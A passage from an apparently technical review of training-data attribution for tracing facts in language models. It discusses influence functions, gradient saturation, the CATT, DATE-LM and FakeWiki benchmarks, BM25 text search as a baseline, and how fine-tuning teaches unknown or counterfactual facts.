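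Adding up the eight separate effects doesn't recover the effect of the group. The loss, −ln p, rises by 0.078 when one of the eight documents goes, which makes 0.63 for eight separate deletions. Deleting all eight together raises it by 4.96. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, address this problem in influence functions, where the usual way to score a group S is to sum the scores of its members. They add a second-order term:

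$$L(q,\theta_{-S}) - L(q,\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_q\,u_S, \qquad u_S=\sum_{z\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Here H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. The new term contains a product for every pair of documents in the group, and a product is large when the two documents affect the query in similar ways. In the example, the first term predicts that deleting all eight documents raises the loss by 0.38, and the second adds 1.45. The total, 1.83, is closer to 4.96 but still far below it, because the deletion is a large change and the formula is accurate only for small ones. Heo and colleagues found that the corrected score followed the results of real retraining better than the plain sum did on six small combinations of dataset and model. They did not test it on fact tracing.

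Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of redundancy directly. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, each containing one true answer and four copies of it, each with one token replaced by a random one. For each record, they compared the average loss on it between models that had trained on it and models that had not.

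The models reproduced answers from records with near-duplicates much better than those from unique records, with scores of 0.36 and 0.07 for overlap with the true text, but each copy was harder to single out. Leaving out a record with near-duplicates raised the loss on it by 0.50 on average, against 1.41 for a unique record. The most influential training example was typically only 1.3 times as influential as the next one when a record had near-duplicates, against about nine times for a unique record. These copies were almost identical, though, and natural documents that share a fact usually have much less text in common.

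### Saturation in the cross-entropy gradient

Redundancy also weakens the gradient that most attribution methods use, because a model that has seen a fact many times predicts it confidently. The training loss −ln p is known as cross-entropy. Substituting p = 1/(1+e⁻ˢ) expresses it in terms of the log-odds, which makes it easy to differentiate:

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-s}), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = -\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}} = -(1-p).$$

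The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta s.$$

The factor 1−p barely changes the gradient at p = 0.007, where it equals 0.993, but it leaves only 5% of the gradient at p = 0.95 and 0.1% at p = 0.999. This effect, called saturation, depends only on how confident the model is, so an injected fact that the model has been trained on 200 times saturates just as a famous natural one does.

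Yu and colleagues derive the same relation and propose scoring documents with the negative log-odds, −s, instead of cross-entropy. Its gradient, −∇s, points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient but lacks the factor 1−p. They also prove that the gradient of −s with respect to the model's raw output scores has a length between 1 and about 1.41, however confident the model is. The gradient with respect to the parameters could still be small for other reasons.

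Saturation matters more in the document's gradient than in the query's. If the answer to the query is one token, its factor 1−p scales every document's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. In a document, each token has its own factor, which is near zero for tokens that state a well-learned fact and near 1 for an adjective that the model could not have predicted. The document's cross-entropy gradient therefore mostly reflects text that the model hasn't learned, which makes it poorly suited to tracing a fact that the model has learned.

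### CATT: changing one property at a time

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to isolate the effect of properties such as redundancy, which FTRACE could not do. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on many versions of an invented training set, changing one property at a time. The versions are nested, so a corpus with ten documents per fact contains all the documents of the corpus with five. They trained three models on each version, each with the documents in a different order.

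The first task, Function Bindings, uses the constant functions mentioned earlier. Their names and return values are new tokens, so the model cannot have learned them in pretraining. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the documents in seven genres, such as a tutorial, a test file or a cheat sheet. Each document has 109 to 170 words and shows the function applied to four numbers. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is". Yu and colleagues excluded the words "the output of" and the inputs from 1 to 100 from these documents, so the model cannot answer by repeating a sentence from them.

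The second task, Rule Routings, uses the made-up queue rules. One rule covers luggage, which has four yes-or-no properties, but the queue depends on only one of them. A bag with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and any other bag goes to the Cedar queue. Every document on this rule contains the same eight worked cases, followed by the rule, which is worded differently in each document. The query is about a new noun, such as "valise", with a combination of properties that no document contains.

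The main experiments use 50 facts and between 1 and 50 documents per fact, so the corpus ranges from 50 to 2,500 documents. N in their Recall@N is the number of documents supporting a fact, so a random ranking would score about 2% at every corpus size.

The table gives results for Function Bindings. TRAK compresses each document's log-odds gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection, then multiplies the document's score by one minus the average probability that the model gives its tokens. The wide version keeps 126,976. EK-FAC is an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the document and query gradients without using a Hessian.

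| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy on new queries | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall of TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Recall of TRAK, wide version | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Recall of EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Recall of TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
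| Recall of Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Recall of BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC found fewer of the supporting documents as redundancy grew, although the model knew the facts at least as well. Redundancy explains only part of TRAK's sharp drop, because the wide version still reached 0.51 with 50 documents per fact. The standard version uses only 4,000 numbers per gradient, which is probably too few to distinguish 2,500 similar documents well.

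Most of the other gradient methods had low recall to begin with. Grad-Dot was at chance even with one document per fact, so having only one source document doesn't guarantee that a method can find it. On Rule Routings, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 at any level of redundancy. EK-FAC scored 0.26 with three documents per rule, 0.32 with ten and 0.12 with fifty, while BM25 found every document.

The number of passes in the second row complicates the result. Yu and colleagues gave every model about 1,000 training steps, so the model read each document 200 times when a fact had one document and 4 times when it had fifty. Keeping the exposures to each fact at about 200 is a sensible way to keep the facts equally well learned, but it means that the number of documents per fact changed together with how thoroughly the model memorized each document. The drop in recall is solid evidence that 200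 exposures spread over many documents are harder to trace than 200 exposures to one, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the model read every document once, as in much of pretraining.

### Distractors and the number of facts

A lexical distractor resembles the query in wording but doesn't support the answer. Yu and colleagues added a one-line distractor, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", for every supporting document in Function Bindings. This example has the same form as the query about f7 and ends with the same answer, but describes another function. With the distractors added, TRAK's recall fell to about zero at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because only the supporting documents contain the name f7.

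When a supporting document was compared only with the distractors for its own query, the gradient methods ranked it above a distractor between 30% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. Document length is part of the reason. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a supporting document about 250, and the standard score averages over tokens, so a few relevant tokens have much more weight in the short text. When Yu and colleagues scored documents with log-odds gradients, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.05 if they averaged over all tokens and 0.85 if they summed.

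TRAK's multiplier made the problem worse by favoring distractors about twentyfold. It was about 0.007 to 0.009 for the supporting documents, which the model had memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, whose random inputs the model couldn't predict. The multiplier is the same factor 1−p, applied here to whole documents.

The number of facts had a smaller effect. Yu and colleagues compared 25, 50 and 100 facts with ten documents each and concluded that the same methods succeed and fail at every size. Their figures for Function Bindings mostly support this, with TRAK falling from 0.32 to 0.24 to 0.16. EK-FAC is an exception, scoring 0.62, 0.67 and then 0.22. Its drop between 50 and 100 facts is larger than its drop from redundancy. They also ran fewer settings with 100 facts, so it is unclear how EK-FAC would do with a few thousand.

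### Dilution and its repair

To find out why the gradient methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens. The useful evidence was concentrated in a few tokens, mainly those that give the answer, and the rest of the document overwhelmed it, a problem they call dilution.

In an example with invented numbers, a 240-token document has five tokens that state the fact, each with a log-odds score of 8. The scores of the other 235 scatter around zero with a typical size of 0.2. The model predicts the five tokens with probability 0.99 and the others with probability 0.3, so cross-entropy multiplies the scores by 1−p, which is 0.01 for the five and 0.7 for the others. The fact then contributes 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 in total, while the random contributions of the other tokens typically sum to about 2 in either direction. Without the factor 1−p, the fact would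 contribute 40 and the other tokens about 3 in either direction.

CATT's documents followed this pattern. When Yu and colleagues used cross-entropy on Function Bindings, answer tokens were about as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as elsewhere in the document. With log-odds, they were 5 to 11 times as common. Changing the loss moved one supporting document for a routing rule from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

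Dilution may also explain why recall falls as documents are added, although Yu and colleagues did not test this. Models trained on more documents per fact made fewer passes over each document, so their training loss ended higher. These models predict the fact confidently but have not memorized the surrounding prose, so the cross-entropy gradients stay large for the prose but not for the fact.

Yu and colleagues' repair replaces cross-entropy with the negative log-odds for every token, and then averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tested the two changes separately for Grad-Dot, on a model with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with standard scoring, 0.30 when they averaged only the top ten token scores, 0.35 when they changed only the loss, and 1.00 when they did both. Over all three settings (the two tasks, and Function Bindings with distractors),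 the combination improved six methods by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (Grad-Dot).

The gains were uneven. Grad-Dot and EK-FAC became nearly perfect on Function Bindings with or without distractors, while TrackStar reached only 0.13 with distractors. On Rule Routings, the best attribution method, EK-FAC, rose from 0.19 to 0.55 but remained far behind BM25. That task requires the model to combine a rule with the properties of a new object, and the useful evidence seems to be spread over more tokens.

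Chang and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the loss when they designed TrackStar. Of the several quantities they tried differentiating, the ordinary loss worked best on real facts from pretraining. TRAK scored near zero on their 19.6 million sentences, which they attributed largely to its log-odds gradients, because TRAK applies the log-odds correction once per document and not token by token. Yu and colleagues apply log-odds to each token, which may account for much of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that CATT's models had learned their facts almost perfectly. The largest model that Chang and colleagues trained answered only 32.4% of their factual prompts correctly, so many of its facts were not saturated and using log-odds would have helped less.

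### How many documents support a natural fact

CATT stops at 50 documents per fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many documents support natural facts. They used software that recognises named entities to count the documents in several pretraining corpora that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. Many questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, had between 100 and 100,000 such documents in the Pile, a public training corpus.

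These counts include irrelevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the counted documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of 1,000 may therefore mean a few hundred supporting documents, which is still far more than CATT uses.

The models answered questions about frequent facts more accurately. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The rare questions don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because people who could see the relevant text did best on the rare questions in a second question set. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy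 fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents and changed little on questions with few, which the model mostly got wrong in both versions. This deletion test avoids the problem in the worked example because it removes all the relevant documents at once, but it can't show what any one document contributed.

Later work on newer models has found similar results. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training corpus, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's document count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. For English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated recalled from missed facts, classifying 82% of the facts correctly.

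A fact's frequency in the query language doesn't always predict whether a model will recall it. When queried in other languages, OLMo-7B recalled some facts that were rare in those languages but frequent in English, so the documents that taught a fact may not be in the query language. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the same model was 84% accurate at naming a star's constellation, although the two names appeared together only about 21 times on average. Perhaps such facts are easier to guess or are stated unusually clearly.

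The shape of this relationship suggests that the worked example is too favorable to natural facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on over 8,900 scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and of how often the topic appears in training data. These two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a family of models. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in the number of documents raises the log-odds of recall by the same amount, so the thousandth document adds much less than the tenth.

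BLOOM's figures give a rough idea of how much less. Its accuracy rises from 25% to 55%, or by 1.3 in log-odds, as the number of documents increases a thousandfold. If the log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of documents, the thousandth document adds about 0.0002. Each natural document in the worked example added 1, about 5,000 times as much. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it treats accuracy across many questions as if it were the model's confidence in one fact. But no attribution method is likely to detect an effect that small reliably among millions of unrelated documents.

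### What CATT cannot show

CATT shows that attribution gets harder with redundancy even when the supporting documents are known exactly. It doesn't show how much harder it gets for natural facts, because its facts are invented and the model learns them by fine-tuning. With 50 facts, 2% of the fact documents support any given query. If a natural fact has 1,000 supporting documents in C4, they make up about 0.0003% of the corpus. CATT's documents are also more uniform than web pages. One language model wrote them for the test, at similar lengths, and each states its fact plainly more than once, whereas a web page may mention Curie's birthplace once in a long article about something else.

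Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, one of the models with Function Bindings scored 31.5%, the one with distractors 19.7%, and the one with Rule Routings 33.9%. A model that lost this much general knowledge while learning 50 facts may store them differently from a model that learned its facts gradually during pretraining. CATT's answers are also all single tokens, while many natural answers, such as a person's full name, are longer.

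A similar test in *DATE-LM* used real facts. It took 285 facts from FTRACE, each with ten supporting examples, and added 5,000 irrelevant examples. Recall among the top 50 results was 0.78 for BM25 and 0.13 for EK-FAC on Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. In CATT, also with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.67 among only the top ten results. Real facts may be much harder to trace with the same number of supporting documents, but the two tests also used different models and training sets. The models in *DATE-LM* had probably read about many of the facts in pretraining, so the ten listed examples were not their only source.

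## Invented names and fixed phrasing as clues for text search

BM25 did well in most of the tests described so far, on both invented and real facts. Its formula explains much of this success and shows how the way researchers write injected documents can help or hinder a text search.

### The weight of a rare word

For a query Q and a document D, BM25 adds up one term for each word w in the query:

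$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{w\in Q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(w)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(w)+0.5}{n(w)+0.5}\right).$$

f(w, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n(w) is the number that contain the word. IDF, the rarity weight, stands for inverse document frequency. Most users choose a k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and a b of 0.75. For fact tracing, Akyürek and colleagues use the words of the prompt and answer together as the query.

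The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, a word that occurs once adds its rarity weight to the score, and a word that occurs three times adds 1.57 times that weight. More occurrences can never raise this above 2.2 times the weight.

In a corpus of one million documents, a made-up name that occurs in 10 documents has a rarity weight of ln(1 + 999,990.5/10.5), or about 11.5. A common place name that occurs in 20,000 documents has a weight of ln(1 + 980,000.5/20,000.5), or about 3.9. A word that occurs in every document has a weight of almost zero.

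Suppose researchers invent a person called Drosk, write ten documents about him, and query the model with "Drosk was born in Warsaw". Under BM25, a document of average length that mentions Drosk and Warsaw once each scores 11.5 + 3.9 = 15.4, ignoring the small contributions of the other words. A travel guide that mentions Warsaw on every page but never mentions Drosk scores at most 2.2 × 3.9, or about 8.6. The documents about Drosk therefore take the top ten places. BM25 would produce the same ranking even if the model had never trained on any of them.

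### How templates work against text search

Fixed phrasing has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers invent 10,000 people and write ten documents about each, all containing the sentence "The birthplace of X is Y". The word "birthplace" then occurs in at least 100,000 of the million documents, so its weight is no more than 2.3. It also adds about the same amount to the score of every injected document, so it doesn't help separate the ten about Drosk from the rest.

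Text search can use the name to find the ten documents about an invented person if they spell it as the query does. If they spell it differently, only the template and the answer match. If a hundred of the invented people were born in Warsaw, a thousand documents then get the same score and only ten are correct, so a random order would put an average of 0.1 correct documents in the top ten. The four spellings of the numbered entities in FTRACE-SYNTH weaken BM25 in this way.

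Documents that share a template can also have similar gradients, so templates don't necessarily give model-based methods an advantage. In CATT, distractors that copied the query's form ruined the gradient methods' results but barely affected BM25's.

The design of an injected-fact benchmark can help or hinder text search in ways that have little to do with what the model learned. Two groups of researchers have tried to remove the clues in the wording.

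### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* argues that earlier benchmarks favour BM25 because the supporting examples share words with the queries. It compares an older setting based on FTRACE with a new one in which many training examples have a false answer.

The new setting uses factual statements from a 2022 work by Meng and colleagues, which is also the source of CounterFact. The researchers chose 20 answers at random, such as Microsoft and Canada, and collected the statements that have them as the correct answer. They held 10% of these statements out of training. In half of the remaining statements for each answer, they replaced the answer with the same other entity each time, so that Google might replace Microsoft. They then added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples. After fine-tuning, they used as queries the held-out statements for which the model gave the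 replacement answer in all five attempts.

In one case, training examples are altered to replace Italy with Canada. One of them states that caciocavallo, a cheese, was created in Canada, and the model later completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The attribution method has to find the altered examples, but the one about cheese shares almost no words with the Ferrero query except the answer.

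This removes most of the overlap, but it also changes the task. A statement about cheese doesn't state or imply where Ferrero died. The model seems to have learned to answer "Canada" where "Italy" would be correct, and the benchmark tests whether a method can find the examples that caused this. The older setting is closer to fact tracing because its supporting examples state the fact in the query.

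The table gives Recall@50 under both settings. Grad-Sim is Grad-Dot with both gradients scaled to the same length. LESS rescales the gradients by their typical size during training, compresses them, and then compares their directions.

| Method | Pythia 1B, old | Pythia 1B, new | Llama 3.2 1B, old | Llama 3.2 1B, new | Llama 3.1 8B, old | Llama 3.1 8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.305 | 0.858 | 0.236 | 0.866 | 0.313 |
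| Hidden states | 0.120 | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.552 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.113 | 0.466 | 0.049 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 0.226 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.226 | 0.493 | 0.129 | 0.584 | 0.257 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.573 | 0.036 | 0.491 |

BM25 went from first place to last on the two smaller models and to second-last on the largest. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the changes, because the two settings have different numbers of supporting examples. Each fact has ten in the old setting. In the new one, the 2,473 statements about the chosen answers would give each replacement about 62 altered examples on average. If all of them count as supporting, Recall@50 could reach only about 0.8.

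The results for the smaller models also depend on few queries. Judging by the size of the training set, the researchers held out about 275 statements. Pythia gave the replacement answer to 9.1% of these and Llama 3.2 to 13.6%, which leaves at most about 25 queries for Pythia and 37 for Llama 3.2, compared with about 120 for the largest model.

BM25's mean reciprocal rank changed much less than its recall, going from 0.680 to 0.771 on Pythia, from 0.797 to 0.683 on Llama 3.2 and from 0.850 to 0.826 on Llama 3.1. BM25 therefore still tended to rank a supporting example at or near the top, probably because the answer itself is a shared word. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, describes the same remaining word overlap in a different design. It uses the difference between a method's scores for a fact and for a false version, such as "Paris is in France"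 and "Paris is in Germany". The words that the two versions share cancel out of BM25's score difference, leaving only a comparison of "France" with "Germany". BM25 did worse on this measure than the best attribution method.

Even in the old setting, the examples BM25 found were not the ones that mattered most to the model. On Llama 3.1, LESS found 3.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, and BM25 found 86.6%. The researchers then retrained the model without the ten examples that each method ranked highest. It answered 29.3% of the queries correctly without LESS's choices and 39.3% without BM25's, so LESS had picked the more influential examples. *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name, reports a similar result for FTRACE-TREX. BM25 was better at finding the labelled abstracts, but TRAK could identify the ones most responsible for the model learning the fact.

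In the new setting, the recall and retraining results agree better but not completely. On Llama 3.1, Grad-Sim and the hidden-state method had almost identical recall. After retraining without the ten examples per entity that Grad-Sim ranked highest, the model still gave the replacement answer to 1.0% of the queries, compared with 20.2% for the hidden-state method and 27.3% for BM25. *DATE-LM* doesn't report a run with ten random examples deleted. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because the researchers had selected queries to which one particular model gave the replacement answer.

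### Fabricated articles in FakeWiki

In the *DataDignity* study, Li and colleagues used whole documents about invented subjects and tried to make the documents' wording misleading. Their FakeWiki corpus has 3,537 fabricated Wikipedia-style articles written by three language models. They removed near-duplicates and any articles whose titles a language model judged to refer to something real. For each article, they generated five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five words.

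Each article has three kinds of variant:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in other words and count as correct sources.
- Retro-generated documents hide the answers inside an article on an unrelated topic, where a simple keyword search shouldn't find them. They also count as correct.
- Anti-documents keep the subject's name and most of the original wording, but change or delete the facts that answer the questions. They count as wrong.

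Li and colleagues trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants for three passes. They then collected the models' answers to the questions under five conditions. The clean condition used the original question. The others replaced many of its content words with unrelated ones, put it into a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or rewrote it indirectly.

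Their main method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that maps a response r and a document D to two vectors. The score s(r, D) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors divided by 0.05. Training uses pairs of responses and correct documents D⁺, together with a set 𝒩 of wrong documents that includes the anti-documents, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)}+\sum_{D\in\mathcal{N}}e^{s(r,D)}}.$$

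If the correct document has a cosine of 0.8 and a single anti-document has 0.7, the scores differ by 2 and the loss is about 0.13. If the two cosines are equal, the loss is 0.69. The network therefore learns to separate documents that share a topic but differ in the facts they contain. Li and colleagues trained the network on responses concerning 80% of the articles and tested it on those concerning the other 20%.

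The second method, SteerFuse, needs no training. It averages the model's hidden states as the model reads a document, compares the average with the vectors the model uses to output the answer's tokens, and combines the result with SBERT, a separate text-embedding model. The baselines are eleven text-retrieval methods. Recall@10 here requires only one correct document in the top ten.

| Condition | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
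|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect question | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and condition, even though Li and colleagues chose that baseline separately for each combination. This is good evidence that training with misleading documents improves retrieval within one corpus, but Li and colleagues didn't test the network on articles from another source.

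Only two of the eleven baselines, both versions of MinHash, are based on shared words, and BM25 is not included. Neither version found a correct document for more than 0.5% of the responses in any condition. MinHash estimates the number of word sequences two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. A 25-word question and answer could therefore overlap with a 500-word article by only about 5%, even if the article contained every word sequence in them. MinHash also gives the invented name no more weight than any other word.

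BM25 would probably have done far better on clean questions that name their subject. If each article has one paraphrase and one anti-document, the name occurs in all three texts. They would usually all fit in the top ten, where one correct document is enough for a perfect Recall@10. The anti-documents make it harder to rank the source first but have little effect on Recall@10.

### Influence or semantic support

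Li and colleagues claim only that ScoringModel detects which documents support the model's answer. They describe a high rank as evidence of that support, not as proof that the document taught the model the answer or caused the output.

Their own tests support this cautious reading. They tried the network with the target model's hidden states, with SBERT embeddings of the question, answer and document, and with both. On clean questions, the embeddings alone did best, with a Recall@10 in the high 70s, although their only information about the target model is the answer it gave. ScoringModel's scores on clean questions were also almost the same for all nine models, between 76.5 and 78.2, even though the models differ in size by a factor of seven and probably didn't learn the articles equally well.

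Hidden states were more useful when the question's words had been replaced, scoring more than three times as high as the embeddings alone. This shows that they contain information about meaning that is no longer in the surface text. As with other methods based on hidden states, it doesn't show that the model learned the answer from the document. Every article was in the training data of every model, so the benchmark has no untrained documents to compare with.

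Li and colleagues also observe that ScoringModel's advantage grows with the size of the target model, and suggest that the hidden states of larger models contain more information about sources. But across the three Llama 3 models, most of the growth came from the baselines getting worse. Averaged over the four altered conditions, ScoringModel scored 49.2 on the model with 1 billion parameters, 49.4 on the one with 3 billion and 51.1 on the one with 8 billion, while the best baseline fell from 44.4 to 39.9 to 24.2.

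In SteerFuse, SBERT accounted for about 96% of the gain from combining the two signals. The activation signal contributed noticeably only when words had been replaced.

Finding a supporting document is still useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot's claim has any basis in its training data, whether or not that document caused the claim. *FASTTRACK* (2024) presents a tracing method that ranks documents by whether they support the claim, and describes this as especially helpful when training documents conflict, as with news reports from different dates. But a developer who wants to stop a model from making a claim by deleting training documents needs to know which documents caused it, and a good score on FakeWiki doesn't show that a method can find them.

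### Rare names in natural facts

Natural facts have rare names too. Chang and colleagues suggest that BM25 did well on C4, which has no injected names, partly because fact tracing depends heavily on shared words. A name found in 10 of C4's 365 million passages has a rarity weight of about 17.4, which is higher than Drosk's because the corpus is larger. The shortcut therefore also works on natural data, and for obscure facts it may be nearly as strong as it is for injected ones.

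Natural names are less reliable clues than invented ones. An invented name often occurs only in documents that state the fact, but a natural name also occurs in documents about other matters, as Kandpal and colleagues found when they checked their counts by hand. FakeWiki's anti-documents imitate this property of natural names.

Real names also refer to different things in different documents, as "Leighton" did in the FTRACE-TREX query about the composer. BM25 cannot match a name when a document uses a nickname or pronoun instead, or is written in another language.

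A name is also a weaker clue when the person is famous. If 5,000 of a million documents mention Marie Curie, her name has a weight of only 5.3, and most of those documents may not include her birthplace. So a test in which BM25 finds a unique invented name is a fair model of tracing facts about obscure people, but not about someone as famous as Curie.

### What would make success informative about the model

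Disguising the wording more heavily would not be enough, because a better text retriever could eventually match the disguised text. The benchmark needs documents that match equally well as text but differ in whether the model trained on them. Researchers could write two documents for each invented fact, with the same name and equally close wording, add one of each pair to the training data at random, and have the attribution method rank both. Across 1,000 pairs, a text-only method such as BM25 or SBERT would rank the trained document higher about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16, so a method that did so 600 times would clearly be using information from the model.

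Such a method might still only recognize documents that the model had memorized. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check that its scores depend on the query, for example by using it to rank Drosk's trained document for a question about someone else. They would also have to repeat the test after swapping the trained and untrained documents, and use only questions that the model answers correctly after training but couldn't answer before.

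Distractors would still be useful. There should be enough documents about Drosk that omit his birthplace to fill the top ten places, so that finding the name isn't sufficient. The baselines should always include BM25, to measure how much of the task can be solved by word matching. The researchers would also have to retrain without the highest-ranked documents before calling any ranking causal.

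## Invented facts and facts that contradict what a model knows

Invented people differ from real ones in their rare names and in what the model has already learned when it first trains on a fact about them. The model may have learned nothing about the subject, something about the subject but not the fact, or a different answer. This affects both the numbers that attribution methods use and how well the model learns the fact.

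### Three starting points

One small set of training documents might say that Drosk, the invented person, was born in Warsaw, which is a fictional fact. Another might say that the composer Kenneth Leighton was born in Wakefield, which is true but unknown to the model. A third might say that Marie Curie was born in Vienna, which is a counterfactual fact like those *DATE-LM* creates by swapping entities. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, calls facts like Leighton's "relevant new knowledge" and facts like Drosk's "completely new knowledge".

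The table uses made-up probabilities to show where each fact might start. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rival's probability to the injected answer's. It measures how far training must move the model's raw output scores before the injected answer ranks first. The last column gives the length of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to those scores at the first training step.

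| Injected fact | Probability of the injected answer | Strongest rival | Gap | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drosk, Warsaw | 0.02 | Moscow, 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Leighton, Wakefield | 0.002 | London, 0.30 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Curie, Vienna | 0.001 | Warsaw, 0.95 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

The gradients are similar in length but differ in direction. The gradient component for each answer other than the injected one equals the probability the model gives that answer. A Drosk document therefore raises the score for Warsaw and slightly lowers the scores for many other cities. A Curie document raises the score for Vienna by about as much, but it also lowers the score for Warsaw almost as strongly. Much of its effect is therefore to weaken a fact the model had already learned.

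Earlier documents counteract the injected ones to different degrees. No earlier document mentions Drosk. Articles that call Leighton British favour London over Wakefield but also Wakefield over Vienna, so they both weaken and support the answer "Wakefield". Thousands of articles say that Curie was born in Warsaw, and a method that multiplies gradients should give them negative scores for the answer "Vienna". A benchmark that checks only the top of the ranking would not test whether it does.

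An answer's starting probability also changes how influential the injected documents look. Suppose that fine-tuning raises all three answers to a probability of 0.95, and that leaving out a fact's whole set of documents returns its answer to its starting probability. The loss then rises by ln(0.95/0.02) ≈ 3.9 for Drosk and by ln(0.95/0.001) ≈ 6.9 for Curie. The Curie documents have nearly twice the causal influence, although both sets taught one fact to the same confidence. Text search would favour the Drosk documents because the name is rare.

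### How fine-tuning teaches unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models learn unknown facts slowly in fine-tuning. The researchers sorted short factual questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared among these 170 answers, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

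They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, making 50 passes over each set. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its accuracy on the held-out questions fell. A linear formula fitted the results well:

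$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

|D| is the number of training questions, and the two N are the numbers of known and unknown training questions that the model answers correctly at that point. If half of the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned everything, it should score about 36.4%.

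The held-out questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model lost knowledge that the new facts did not contradict. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a model on unknown facts only. At its best point in training, it correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the original model had always got right. After it had learned the whole training set, it correctly answered 55.8% of them. The drop was smaller, but still present, for types of relation that did not occur in fine-tuning.

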